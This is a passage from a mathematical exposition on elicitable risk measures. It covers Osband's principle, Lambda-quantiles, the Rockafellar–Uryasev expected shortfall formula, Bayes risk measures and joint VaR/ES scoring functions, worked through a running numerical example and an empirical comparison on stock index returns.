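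This fails if a loss of z is unacceptable however small p is, a case that one of Weber's conditions excludes. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) shows that for convex measures one can drop Weber's conditions and allow ℓ to be infinite for large losses. Its theorem characterises the measures with convex level sets, a slightly weaker property than elicitability. For example, let ℓ(z) be z up to 30 and infinite beyond. The measure is then the mean or the largest possible loss minus 30, whichever is larger, and equals 20 in the running example. It has convex level sets, but a score with finite penalties cannot elicit it, because a tiny chance of a large loss can again change its value abruptly.

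Conversely, *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (Ince, Moresco and colleagues, 2025) cites Bellini and Bignozzi's result that a shortfall measure is elicitable if ℓ is left-continuous and strictly increasing on one side of zero and slightly past it. The corresponding score is the integral of ℓ from 0 to y − x.

The theorem about coherent measures now follows. Scaling the position must not change whether it is acceptable, so ℓ must be a power of the gain or loss on each side of zero, with the same exponent on both. Convexity of ℓ requires an exponent of at least 1 for losses and at most 1 for gains, so the exponent must be 1. It also requires the slope for losses to be at least the slope for gains, so the measure must be an expectile with τ of at least one half.

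### Osband's principle

Most elicitable measures have many strictly consistent scores. Osband's principle describes them all in terms of an identification function V, with its sign chosen so that the expected value is positive when the forecast is too high. If the expected score is smooth and the class of distributions is rich enough, then

slope of E[S(x, Y)] in x = k(x) E[V(x, Y)],

where k(x) is positive, except perhaps at isolated points, and does not depend on the distribution.

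The reason is that, for a fixed forecast x, the slope and the expected V are both averages over Y and therefore linear in the distribution. If x is too high for one distribution and too low for another, some mixture of the two has an expected V of zero. This makes x the best forecast for the mixture, so the slope there is also zero. Both can be zero at the same mixture only if the ratio of slope to expected V is the same for the two distributions. That common ratio is k(x), and it cannot be negative, because the expected score would then fall as the forecast moved away from the true value.

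One can therefore find the scores by multiplying V by k and integrating from y to x. For the mean, V(x, y) = x − y, and with φ″ = k the integral is

∫ φ″(r)(r − y) dr = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

which is Savage's family, often called Bregman scores. For the quantile, V keeps the same value all the way from y to x, so the integral is a multiple of g(x) − g(y) with g′ = k. The expectile works like the mean with an extra factor a, which is τ if the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 − τ otherwise.

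| Measure | V(x, y) | Consistent scores |
|---|---|---|
| α-quantile | 1{y ≤ x} − α | (1{y ≤ x} − α)(g(x) − g(y)), g increasing |
| Mean | x − y | φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), φ convex |
| τ-expectile | a(x − y) | a(φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)), φ convex |

Gneiting gives conditions for all three. Scores are strictly consistent when g is strictly increasing or φ is strictly convex, provided the expected scores are finite.

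The choice of φ cannot change the best forecast for a known distribution, but it determines which errors matter most. For positive losses, φ(x) = −log x gives the score y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of loss to forecast. Forecasting 5 when 10 happens then gets the same penalty as forecasting 500 when 1,000 happens, whereas squared error penalises the second mistake 10,000 times as heavily. The choice can also make the score usable for more distributions. To score forecasts of a conditional mean, Emmer and colleagues use φ(x) = x²/(1 + |x|), which grows only linearly, so the expected score is finite whenever the mean is, even if the variance is infinite.

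One can also concentrate k at a single threshold θ. The quantile score is then 1 − α if the loss is at most θ and the forecast is above it, α if the forecast is at most θ and the loss is above it, and 0 otherwise. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* shows that every consistent quantile score is a mixture of these elementary scores, and that expectiles have a similar representation. A forecast that does better at every threshold therefore does better under every consistent score.

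The same method covers measures between the quantile and the expectile. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) studies the Huber functional, which is the solution to the balance equation after the sizes of the deviations are capped. With both caps at 20 and τ = 0.95, its value in the running example is 16.5. It falls to the quantile, 10, when the caps are very small, and equals the expectile, 22.4, when there are no caps.

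### Starting from the score

Ince and colleagues reverse the usual question. They start with a score and ask which properties its minimiser has. Their scores have the form

S(x, y) = φ(|x − y|) μ(x, y),

where φ is convex and increasing from φ(0) = 0, and μ lies between 0 and 1 and does not fall as the forecast moves away from the outcome. The first factor measures the size of the error, and the second can treat forecasts that are too high differently from those that are too low. The mean, quantiles, expectiles and shortfall measures all have scores of this form. (The formal definition also requires μ to be convex. That can't be intended, since a bounded convex function on the whole plane is constant, and the examples in the paper don't satisfy it.)

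Each property of the measure then corresponds to a condition on the score. If μ depends only on the difference x − y, the measure shifts with cash. If φ is a power and rescaling both arguments leaves μ unchanged, the measure scales with the position. If the score is jointly convex in x and y, the measure is monotone.

With φ(z) = z³ and the weights 0.95 and 0.05, the minimiser in the running example is 23.8. The resulting measure shifts with cash, scales and is monotone, but it is not an expectile, so by Ziegel's theorem it must penalise diversification for some pairs of losses. The construction makes it easy to design new measures, but it can't produce a new coherent one.

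### Lambda-quantiles

In 2014, Frittelli and others proposed letting the level of a quantile depend on the size of the loss. The Lambda-quantile is the smallest x (or the infimum, if there is no smallest) at which F(x) reaches Λ(x), where Λ is a chosen function with values between 0 and 1. For example, suppose Λ is 0.98 below 30 and 0.95 from 30 upwards. In the running example, F is 0.96 between 10 and 50, which is below Λ before 30 and above it from 30 on, so the Lambda-quantile is 30. The ordinary VaR is 10 at level 0.95 and 50 at level 0.98.

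Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, study the general case, in which Λ may rise and fall. They use the score

S(x, y) = ∫ (1{y ≤ t} − Λ(t)) dt, with t running from y to x,

which is the pinball score when Λ is constant. The slope of its expected value is F(x) − Λ(x). If F is below Λ up to some point and above it afterwards, that point is the only minimiser. Bellini and Liebrich prove that the score is strictly consistent for every measurable Λ on the class of distributions with a finite mean that cross Λ exactly once in this way. Osband's principle again gives a whole family of scores, with a weight k(t) inside the integral.

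Ordinary quantiles satisfy the single-crossing condition automatically unless F is flat at the chosen level, but the condition can fail if Λ rises. Let Λ be 0.95 below 30 and 0.98 from 30 upwards. The Lambda-quantile of the example is now 10, because F(10) = 0.96 exceeds 0.95. But Λ jumps above F at 30, and F crosses it a second time at 50. The expected score rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 between 10 and 30 and falls by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 between 30 and 50, so its minimum is at 50 rather than 10.

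Without the restriction to a single crossing, the level sets may not even be convex. Bellini and Liebrich show that, if Λ doesn't oscillate infinitely often just to the right of any point, the level sets are convex unless Λ somewhere jumps down and immediately starts to rise again. They are always convex when Λ is decreasing.

Lambda-quantiles are consistent with the earlier theorems because adding a fixed amount to every loss generally doesn't change them by that amount. With the decreasing Λ from the first example, adding 25 to every loss raises the Lambda-quantile from 30 to 35. A risk manager who reads the number as required capital would then set aside only 5 more to cover a certain extra loss of 25.

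## How can minimising over an auxiliary variable still give expected shortfall?

Expected shortfall (ES) is not elicitable, but it is the minimum value of a simple expected loss that contains an auxiliary variable v. The expected loss reaches this minimum when v equals VaR.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Suppose a firm sets aside a reserve v against the loss Y. The reserve costs its face value, and every unit of loss beyond it costs 1/(1 − α), which is 20 at α = 0.95. The expected total cost is

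G(v) = v + E[(Y − v)⁺]/(1 − α).

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proved in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the minimum value of G is ES. If several reserves attain this minimum, they form an interval with VaR at its left end. The proof assumes a continuous loss distribution. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers distributions with jumps, such as the one in the running example.

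Raising the reserve by a small amount h costs h and saves h/(1 − α) whenever the loss exceeds v, so the slope of G is

1 − (1 − F(v))/(1 − α) = (F(v) − α)/(1 − α).

This is the slope of the expected pinball score divided by 1 − α, so G too is lowest at the α-quantile.

Let q be the VaR. ES is the average of the quantiles at all levels from α to 1. Each of these quantiles equals q plus some excess, so ES is q plus the average excess. Quantiles at levels below α never exceed q, so only the top 1 − α share of outcomes contributes to E[(Y − q)⁺]. Dividing that expectation by 1 − α gives the average excess, so ES = q + E[(Y − q)⁺]/(1 − α) = G(q). The argument also holds when the distribution has jumps.

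| Reserve v | Expected cost of the uncovered loss | G(v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 52 |
| 10 | 32 | 42 |
| 30 | 16 | 46 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

The pinball score equals (1 − α)(v − y) + (y − v)⁺, so its expected value is (1 − α)(G(v) − E[Y]). The minimum of this expected value is (1 − α)(ES − E[Y]), the 1.97 found earlier, whereas the minimum of G is ES.

More generally, adding a term that depends only on the outcome shifts the expected loss by the same amount at every x, so the minimiser stays the same but the minimum value can change. In an example from Frongillo and Kash, dropping the y² term from squared error leaves x² − 2xy, which still elicits the mean. Its minimum expected value is minus the square of the mean, or −6.76 in the running example, whereas the minimum for squared error is the variance, 99.24.

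Rockafellar and Uryasev later generalised these relations into the risk quadrangle, which *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) revisits and extends. The quadrangle links four quantities through one statistic. When that statistic is VaR, the "error" is the pinball score divided by 1 − α, and its minimum is the "deviation", 39.4 in the example. Adding the mean gives the "risk", 42. The fourth quantity, "regret", is the expected cost of having no reserve, 52.

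The formula's original purpose was choosing portfolios. If the loss depends on a decision, minimising G over the decision and v together gives the lowest ES that any decision achieves, without working out VaR first. When the loss is convex in the decision, the joint problem is also convex, so every local minimum is global. With simulated scenarios and a portfolio of fixed weights, the joint problem reduces to a linear programme. VaR, by contrast, can have many local minima as a function of the weights.

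Papers that count profits as positive write G in terms of the profit X = −Y. With x = −v and the small tail probability a = 1 − α, the objective becomes E[(x − X)⁺]/a − x, the version in *Isotonic regression for functionals of elicitation complexity greater than one* (2021). The minimiser is the a-quantile of profits, −10 in the example, and the minimum is still 42.

### Small errors in the auxiliary variable

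If the loss has a smooth density f near VaR, G is flat at its lowest point. A reserve v that misses the VaR q by a little therefore changes the result only to second order:

G(v) − ES ≈ f(q)(v − q)²/(2(1 − α)).

A standard normal loss has a 95% VaR of 1.645 and an ES of 2.063. Evaluating G at a mistaken VaR of 1.745 gives 2.072, which is 0.01 too high. Averaging all losses above 1.745 gives 2.149, an error almost nine times as large. The errors differ because G fixes the tail probability at 5 per cent, whereas the average uses whatever probability lies above the threshold.

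In the running example, the distribution jumps at VaR, so G has a kink there and a small error in the reserve raises G in proportion to the error's size. G is 43 at a reserve of 9 and 42.2 at a reserve of 11.

This flatness helps with regression. One can fit VaR first, use it to compute v + (Y − v)⁺/(1 − α) for each observation, and then estimate the mean of that quantity. *High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall Regression* (2023) reports that error from the quantile step does not affect the asymptotic distribution of the ES coefficients, a property called Neyman orthogonality. *Expected Shortfall Panel Regression* (2026) gives a finite-sample bound in which, with T time periods, the sampling error of the ES step shrinks like 1/√T and the contribution of the quantile step shrinks faster.

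Under the true distribution, a wrong v can only make G too high. But in a finite sample, choosing v to minimise the sample version of G makes the estimate of ES slightly too low on average, because the chosen v also fits the noise in that sample.

### Why this does not make expected shortfall elicitable

In the running example, a consistent score for ES would have its lowest expected value at a forecast of 42. G is lowest at 10, and at 42 it equals 48.4. A forecaster scored by v + 20(Y − v)⁺ should therefore report VaR. Their average score will approach ES over many independent draws of Y, but the score doesn't reward them for knowing ES.

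The distinction matters most when the distribution changes from day to day. Suppose half of all days are calm, with an ES of 10, and the other half are turbulent, with an ES of 74. An analyst who can see which type of day it is, and chooses the best v for each, gets an average score of 42. This is the average of the two ES values, but many other pairs have the same average, so it is not a forecast for either type of day. *Statistical Learning of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2022) points out that ES must appear as a minimiser if we want to learn how it depends on market conditions by minimising a score. This becomes possible when VaR and ES are forecast together.

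The coin argument from earlier takes only one line of algebra. Let L(v, y) be any loss and R its minimum expected value. If F₀ and F₁ are two distributions and the second has weight p, then

R((1 − p)F₀ + pF₁) = min over v of {(1 − p)E₀[L(v, Y)] + pE₁[L(v, Y)]} ≥ (1 − p)R(F₀) + pR(F₁),

because neither expectation can fall below its own minimum. So R is concave in mixtures. Both sides are equal only if a single v is best for both distributions.

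The two earlier examples, a certain loss of 1 and a loss of 2 with probability 0.025, both have an ES of 1. The best v is 1 for the certain loss and 0 for the risky one. An equal mixture of the two must use a single v, and the best choice is 1. The two objectives are then 1 and 1.5, and their average is the 1.25 calculated earlier.

If two distributions have the same minimum value but no minimiser in common, mixing them raises the minimum value, so the level sets are not convex. A minimum value can therefore be elicitable only if it determines the minimiser. ES does not determine its minimiser, VaR, since an ES of 42 is compatible with any VaR up to 42. Likewise, the variance does not determine the mean.

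### Pairs of minimiser and minimum

Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall*, call a minimiser and its minimum value a Bayes pair. The name comes from decision theory, where the Bayes risk is the smallest expected loss any forecast can achieve under a given distribution. The last column of the table uses τ = 0.95 and γ = 0.1.

| Loss L(v, y) | Minimiser | Minimum value | Running example |
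|---|---|---|---|
| v + (y − v)⁺/(1 − α) | VaR | ES | 10 and 42 |
| squared error | mean | variance | 2.6 and 99.24 |
| absolute error | median | mean absolute deviation from the median | 0 and 2.6 |
| τ((y − v)⁺)² + (1 − τ)((v − y)⁺)² | τ-expectile | variantile | 22.4 and 52.0 |
| v + (exp(γ(y − v)) − 1)/γ | entropic risk measure | entropic risk measure | 19.46 and 19.46 |

Frongillo and Kash introduced the variantile, a variance with unequal weights on the two sides. The mean absolute deviation equals the mean here because the median is 0 and the loss is never negative.

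In the last row, the slope of the expected loss is 1 − E[exp(γ(Y − v))]. Setting it to zero gives v = (1/γ) log E[exp(γY)]. At that v, the expected value of exp(γ(Y − v)) is 1, so the second part of the loss averages zero and the minimum expected loss equals the minimiser v.

The parameter γ measures aversion to large losses. As γ falls towards zero, the entropic measure approaches the mean, and as γ grows, it approaches the largest possible loss. In the running example, the measure is 3.2 at γ = 0.01 and 46.8 at γ = 1. The measure isn't coherent, because it grows faster than the position. Doubling Y at γ = 0.1 raises it from 19.5 to 67.8.

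The minimiser and the minimum also form similar pairs when the distribution is uncertain. Righi, Müller and Moresco (2022), in *A risk measurement approach from risk-averse stochastic optimization of score functions*, replace the expected score with its largest value over a set of distributions. For convex scores that depend only on the forecast error, the minimiser is still monotone and adding cash still shifts it by the same amount, and they show that the minimum behaves like a measure of deviation.

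### Which measures of capital are minimum values?

Variance and the mean absolute deviation do not change when cash is added, so neither can serve directly as a capital requirement. Embrechts and colleagues asked which coherent measures are minimum values of an expected loss. They found that the question needs a condition on the minimiser, because otherwise far too many measures would qualify.

In the running example, the best reserves for ES at levels 0.95 and 0.99 are 10 and 50, and the average of the two ES values is (42 + 50)/2 = 46. If the same reserve is used for both levels, the minimum is 50. But two reserves can be encoded as one number, for instance by interleaving their decimal digits, and the average of the two ES values is then a minimum over that single number. Embrechts and colleagues prove that a coding of this kind works for the minimum over any collection of expected losses,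 provided the minimum is reached. The resulting minimiser is just a code, so it is not a meaningful quantity to estimate.

They therefore require the minimiser to shift with cash, so that if every loss grows by 5, the minimiser also grows by 5. This puts the minimiser on the same scale as the loss. They call a minimum value a Bayes risk measure when its minimiser meets this requirement, as all five in the table do.

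Their main theorem concerns losses with a finite mean. It states that the coherent Bayes risk measures are exactly the weighted averages of ES and the mean,

λ ES + (1 − λ) E[Y], with λ between 0 and 1.

The proof narrows down the loss function step by step. If the measure and its minimiser both shift with cash, one can subtract the minimiser from Y, which moves the best v to zero. A single function w(z) = L(0, z) then determines everything:

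R(Y) = min over v of {v + E[w(Y − v)]}.

Because the measure is monotone and never penalises diversification, w can be taken as non-decreasing and convex. Because the measure must also scale with the position, w is linear on each side of zero, with a slope a between 0 and 1 for gains and a slope b of at least 1 for losses. Apart from the boundary case where it is the mean, the measure equals aE[Y] plus (1 − a) times ES at level (b − 1)/(b − a). With a = 0 and b = 20, this is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula at level 0.95. With a = 0.5 and b = 10.5, it is the equal-weighted average of the mean and ES at the same level, which is 22.3 in the running example.

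Requiring comonotonic additivity in place of coherence leads to the same family. The mean is ruled out by the further condition that if a sequence of losses converges to Y, the limit of their risks must not be below the risk of Y. For example, consider a gain of n with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise, with the sequence arranged to converge to zero in almost every state. The mean loss is −1 for every n, which is below the limit's risk of zero. ES excludes these rare gains once n is large, so it gives the correct limit of zero.

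The mean is the only weighted average of ES and the mean that is also an expectile, and the expectiles are Ziegel's coherent elicitable measures. Embrechts and colleagues show that the overlap is larger without the scaling requirement. Among measures that are monotone, shift with cash and assign zero to a certain loss of zero, only the entropic ones are both elicitable and Bayes. These include the mean as the case γ = 0.

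The intuition comes from decision theory. An elicitable measure has convex level sets, and a measure that is a minimum value is concave in mixtures. Together with some continuity, these properties imply that replacing one ingredient of a mixture with another of equal risk leaves the mixture's risk unchanged. By a classical theorem, the measure then has the form u⁻¹(E[u(Y)]) for some increasing function u. It shifts with cash only if u is linear or exponential, and concavity in mixtures rules out exponentials with a negative γ.

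Expectiles other than the mean are therefore not concave in mixtures. Embrechts and colleagues remark that this is surprisingly hard to verify directly in general, but a numerical example shows it for the 0.95-expectile. Let one loss be 10 with probability 0.10 and otherwise 0. Let another be 10 with probability 0.10, 50 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0. Their 0.95-expectiles are 6.8 and 14.7, which average 10.7. An equal mixture of the two has a 0.95-expectile of only 9.6, so the 0.95-expectile cannot be the minimum value of an expected score.

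### Optimised certainty equivalents

The form v + E[w(Y − v)] is older than the theorem. Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced it in 1986 under the name optimised certainty equivalent (OCE). In terms of losses it is

ρ(Y) = inf over v of {v + E[ℓ(Y − v)]},

where ℓ is convex, ℓ(0) = 0 and ℓ(z) is never less than z. The firm pays v now and suffers a penalty ℓ on whatever remains, and the OCE is the lowest total cost. Taking ℓ(z) = z⁺/(1 − α) gives ES, and ℓ(z) = (exp(γz) − 1)/γ gives the entropic measure. With ℓ(z) = z + κz² the result is the mean plus κ times the variance.

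That last measure isn't monotone, because its ℓ also penalises large gains. With κ = 1, a position that gains 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has a risk of −1 + 9 = 8. Holding nothing has a risk of 0, although it never gives a better outcome. Authors who want monotone measures require ℓ to be non-decreasing.

When ℓ is smooth and the minimum lies where the slope is zero, the minimising v satisfies E[ℓ′(Y − v)] = 1. This equation defines a shortfall risk measure with loss function ℓ′ − 1, so the auxiliary variable is itself a risk measure. In *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026) estimate this shortfall measure from a sample, use it to obtain the OCE, and derive bounds on the mean squared error.

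A characterisation of OCEs by axioms came only recently, in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026). Its new axiom concerns two institutions that toss a fair coin to decide who takes which of two losses. Before the toss, they may agree on a side payment that depends on the result. The axiom requires that, with the best payment, the risk each institution faces before the toss equals the average of the risks of the two losses taken separately.

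Every OCE satisfies this. The coin toss creates a mixture, for which the same v must be used for both losses, and a side payment shifts the losses relative to each other so that the same v is best for both. In the example with the certain loss of 1, whoever gets the certain loss should receive 0.5 from the other party, which makes both VaRs 0.5 and lowers the ES of the mixture from 1.25 to 1. VaR fails, and the average of two ES measures at different levels can fail because each level may need a different payment.

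Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that only two more axioms are needed to single out the OCEs. The risk of a guaranteed loss must equal its amount, and spreading a loss out around the same mean must never make it less risky.

### Entropic value at risk and the wider class

Some useful measures are minima over an auxiliary variable without being OCEs. Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, cover many of them with the form

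ρ(Y) = inf over v of h(E[f(Y, v)], v),

where h is strictly increasing in its first argument. The function f is a convex scoring function, which they define as any function f(y, v) that is convex in v for every outcome y. The expected value of f is then convex in v too. Despite the name, f need not be a consistent score for ρ or have its minimum at v = y. OCEs correspond to f(y, v) = ℓ(y − v) and h(x, v) = v + x. (For ES, Han and colleagues write the factor as 1/α, although their own definition of ES requires 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.95, the printed factor would give 2.7 in the running example.)

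The extra function h makes room for entropic value at risk,

EVaR(Y) = inf over t > 0 of (1/t) log(E[exp(tY)]/(1 − α)).

EVaR equals the entropic measure with γ = t plus log(1/(1 − α))/t, minimised over t. A smaller t lowers the entropic measure but raises the second term. In the running example, the minimising t is about 0.137 and EVaR is 48.6, between the ES of 42 and the largest loss of 50. EVaR is never below ES at the same level.

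Han and colleagues write t = exp(v) so that the auxiliary variable v can range over all real numbers. The scoring function is then exp(y exp(v))/(1 − α), which is convex in v as long as losses are never negative. The function h(x, v) becomes exp(−v) log x.

EVaR is coherent but is not an average of ES and the mean. Embrechts and colleagues use a measure of the same form to show why their theorem needs its condition on the minimiser. Adding 5 to every loss raises EVaR by 5 but leaves the minimising t unchanged, and doubling every loss halves that t.

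## How can expected shortfall be estimated jointly with value at risk?

No score elicits ES alone, but some scores elicit VaR and ES as a pair. The forecaster reports two numbers, v for VaR and e for ES. The score then uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev loss

L(v, y) = v + (y − v)⁺/(1 − α),

whose expected value G(v) is lowest at VaR and equals ES there.

### Building the joint score

The squared difference between e and L(v, y) does not work as a joint score, because minimising it can select a v that makes L predictable rather than one that makes L small on average. In the running example no loss exceeds 50, so L(50, y) is always 50, and a forecaster who reports 50 for both numbers always has a penalty of zero. The true pair, a VaR of 10 and an ES of 42, has an expected penalty of 24,576, because L(10, y) is 10 for the two smaller outcomes and 810 for a loss of 50.

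Frongillo and Kash give a form that avoids this problem and works for any loss L whose minimum expected value is the target:

S(v, e, y) = H(e) + h(e)(L(v, y) − e),

where h is positive and strictly decreasing, and H is an integral of h. The expected score is H(e) + h(e)(G(v) − e).

The curve H has a decreasing slope h, so it bends downwards and lies below all its tangent lines. For a fixed v, the expected score is the height, at the point G(v), of the tangent that touches H at e. This height is at least H(G(v)), and equals it only if e = G(v). The best e for any v is therefore G(v), which gives an expected score of H(G(v)). Since h is positive, H is increasing, so the forecaster can lower this score only by lowering G(v). The minimum is therefore at v = VaR and e = ES, and nowhere else if VaR is unique.

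The proof does not use the formula for L, so the same construction works for the other pairs of minimiser and minimum, such as the expectile and the variantile. Frongillo and Kash found the construction by studying an earlier score for ES. They note that Brehmer independently obtained a similar result and that Peter Grünwald had used a version of it in work on data compression.

A convenient choice when ES is positive is h(e) = 1/e. Then H(e) is the natural logarithm of e, and the score is

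S(v, e, y) = log e + L(v, y)/e − 1.

In the running example it has these expected values:

| Reported VaR | Reported ES | G(v) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 42 | 3.74 |
| 0 | 42 | 52 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 21 | 42 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 84 | 42 | 3.93 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 3.91 |

When the VaR forecast is correct, the extra penalty for a wrong ES forecast depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the true ES. The penalty is 0.31 for reporting half the true ES and 0.19 for reporting double, so this score penalises understating risk more than overstating it by the same factor.

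Unlike G alone, the joint score also rewards knowing which days have the higher ES. In the earlier example, half the days have an ES of 10 and the other half 74. Reporting the right VaR with an ES of 42 every day gives an average joint score of 3.74, while reporting the right VaR with ES values of 10 and 74 on the right days lowers the average to 3.30.

For a sample from one fixed distribution, minimising the joint score gives the same estimates as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Whatever h is, these are the sample VaR and the minimum of the sample version of G. The choice of h affects the estimates when v and e depend on market conditions through a model that can't fit every day exactly. With h(e) = 1/e, an error in VaR counts for less on days when the forecast ES is high, so a few turbulent months are less likely to dominate the fit.

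### The full class of scores

In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, Fissler and Ziegel were the first to prove in full generality that VaR and ES are jointly elicitable. Their result disproved a 2015 conjecture by Frongillo and Kash that any elicitable pair with a non-elicitable member can be converted one-to-one into quantities that are each elicitable. Every earlier example, such as mean and variance, could be converted this way.

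Fissler and Ziegel also described essentially all the scores that work. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, state the result for losses. In the notation used here, the scores are

S(v, e, y) = (1{y ≤ v} − α)(g(v) − g(y)) + H(e) + h(e)(L(v, y) − e) + a(y),

where a(y) is any term that depends only on the outcome. There are two conditions:

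- h is strictly decreasing, with H an integral of h as before.
- For every e, the function g(v) + h(e)v/(1 − α) is strictly increasing in v.

Any such score is strictly consistent for distributions with a finite mean and a unique α-quantile, provided the expected scores are finite. Conversely, if the class of distributions is rich and the expected scores are smooth enough, every strictly consistent score has this form.

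The second condition arises because L(v, y) equals the pinball score divided by 1 − α, plus y. For a fixed e, the terms that contain v therefore add up to an ordinary quantile score, with g(v) + h(e)v/(1 − α) as its increasing function. VaR then minimises the expected score over v for every e, and with v set to VaR, the tangent argument gives e = ES. When g = 0, the condition reduces to h being positive, as in the form above.

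In 2014, Acerbi and Székely proposed a score that uses a negative h and offsets it with g. It sets h(e) = −(1 − α)e and g(v) = Wv²/2 for some constant W, so the second condition becomes e < Wv. The running example satisfies this with W = 5, since e = 42 and Wv = 50. But no W is large enough for a loss that occurs with probability 0.03, because its 95% VaR is zero and its ES is positive. Acerbi and Székely had shown only that the true pair is a local minimum. Fissler and Ziegel proved that it is the global minimum whenever the condition holds.

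No score in the class is a sum of one part for VaR and another for ES. If one were, its second part would elicit ES alone, which is impossible. The joint score is therefore a counterexample to Osband's statement that any score for a vector containing a quantile must split in this way.

The conditions on g and h still leave a choice of score. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, argue for the 1/e version because a change of units, such as multiplying all losses and forecasts by 100, doesn't alter the difference between two forecasters' scores. They prove that, when VaR and ES are both positive, this is the only score in the class with that property, apart from irrelevant constants. Assuming they are positive is harmless for the daily loss on a stock index, but the assumption can fail for an insurance policy that rarely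 pays out, where VaR may be zero.

### Fitting the pair to stock returns

Patton and colleagues used the 1/e score to estimate models in which VaR and ES change every day. The models specify how the two numbers depend on past returns but assume no particular shape for the return distribution. The simplest new one has a single moving part, κ, which works like the logarithm of volatility. Written for losses, it is

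v = a exp(κ), e = b exp(κ), with b > a > 0,

next κ = βκ + γ(1{y ≥ v} y/((1 − α)e) − 1).

The last bracket is the negative of the score's slope with respect to κ, and it averages zero when the forecasts are right. At α = 0.95 it is −1 on days when the loss stays below VaR and 19 when the loss equals the forecast ES. So the forecasts jump after a large loss and otherwise drift back towards their long-run level.

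Three other models vary this idea. The first gives VaR and ES separate equations. The second is a GARCH model, the standard model of volatility, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and squared return. Its parameters are normally estimated by maximum likelihood, but here they are chosen to minimise the joint score. The third is a hybrid that adds yesterday's absolute return to the single-κ model, so that returns on ordinary days also help update the forecasts.

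Patton and colleagues tested the estimation method on simulated returns from a GARCH process, with 2,500 or 5,000 days and 1,000 repetitions. Maximum likelihood was the most accurate, but it had an advantage because the fitted volatility model was the true one. Compared with maximum likelihood, the joint score gave VaR and ES estimates with average errors about 30 per cent larger for normal shocks and 16 per cent larger for skewed, heavy-tailed ones. With the pinball score alone, the errors were 40 and 24 per cent larger. Nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals covered the true parameters 88 to 96 per cent of the time for levels up to α = 0.95, but too rarely at 0.975 and 0.99, even though 2,500 days is ten years of trading.

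The real data were daily returns on the S&P 500, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, the Nikkei 225 and the FTSE 100 from 1990 to 2016, with at least 6,630 days for each index. Patton and colleagues estimated the parameters on the first ten years, kept them fixed, and compared forecasts over the remaining seventeen. The comparison covered the four new models, three GARCH models estimated by likelihood, and three rolling windows, which take the sample VaR and ES of the last 125, 250 or 500 days.

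At α = 0.95, the single-κ model had the lowest average score for both American indices, and the hybrid had the lowest for the Nikkei and the FTSE. The 500-day window was the worst. On the S&P 500, the single-κ model was significantly better than all the rolling windows and the GARCH model with normal shocks. Its lead over the two more flexible GARCH models was not significant, with t-statistics of 1.48 and 1.16. The new models also had an advantage because they were fitted with the same score that was used to rank them.

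Patton and colleagues also tested whether the forecast errors averaged zero and were unpredictable. Only the single-κ model passed for both VaR and ES on the two American indices. Every model except the rolling windows passed on the Nikkei, and all ten failed on the FTSE.

The ranking changed further out in the tail. At α = 0.99, the GARCH model fitted with the joint score did best across the four indices, followed by the likelihood-based GARCH model that makes no assumption about the shape of the shocks. The same two led at 0.975, the level banking regulators use for ES. This is probably because the single-κ model uses only losses beyond VaR, which at α = 0.99 occur on two or three days a year, while a GARCH model uses every return.

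The joint score makes it possible to fit ES directly, but the evidence for a large gain over a good volatility model is weak. The two-step regressions described earlier are an alternative that needs no joint minimisation.

### How many numbers does a measure need?

For mean and variance, L(m, y) is the squared error (y − m)². With h(s) = 1/s, the joint score for a reported mean m and variance s is

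log s + (y − m)²/s − 1.

Its expected value in the running example is 4.60 at the true pair (2.6, 99.24) and 4.67 at (0, 99.24). Apart from constants, the score is twice the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, so maximising a normal likelihood recovers the mean and variance even when the losses are not normal. Similarly, one of the joint scores for VaR and ES corresponds to the negative log-likelihood of an asymmetric Laplace distribution, a 2017 result by Taylor that Patton and colleagues cite.

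The earlier route to the variance, through the means of Y and Y², works without L but also requires two numbers.

Frongillo and Kash define the elicitation complexity of a measure as the smallest k for which the measure is a function of k jointly elicitable quantities. The squared mean has complexity 1 because it is a function of the mean.

Without a restriction, every measure would have complexity 1. The values of the distribution function at all rational numbers determine the whole distribution, and one can pack this countable list into a single real number, much as one can interleave the digits of two reserves. A score for whole distributions elicits this number, and any risk measure is a function of it. Nobody could fit a regression to such a number, so Frongillo and Kash require the reported quantities to have an identification function with as many components as there are reports.

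Under this condition, variance needs exactly two numbers if the class of distributions is convex and rich enough. Suppose a single number T were enough. Two distributions with the same T would then have the same variance, and their mixtures would also have that variance because T has convex level sets. But mixing two distributions of equal variance raises the variance unless their means are equal, so distributions with the same T must also have the same mean.

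With an identification function, fixing T imposes one linear equation on the probabilities, and fixing the mean also imposes one. All distributions with a given T have the same mean, and since a single equation defines each set, the set of distributions with that T must equal the set with that mean. All distributions with that mean would then have the same variance, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to ES, with VaR in place of the mean.

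Complexity also depends on the class of distributions. If losses can only be 0, 10 or 50, two probabilities determine the distribution, so no measure needs more than two numbers. Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, has infinite complexity on rich classes of densities.

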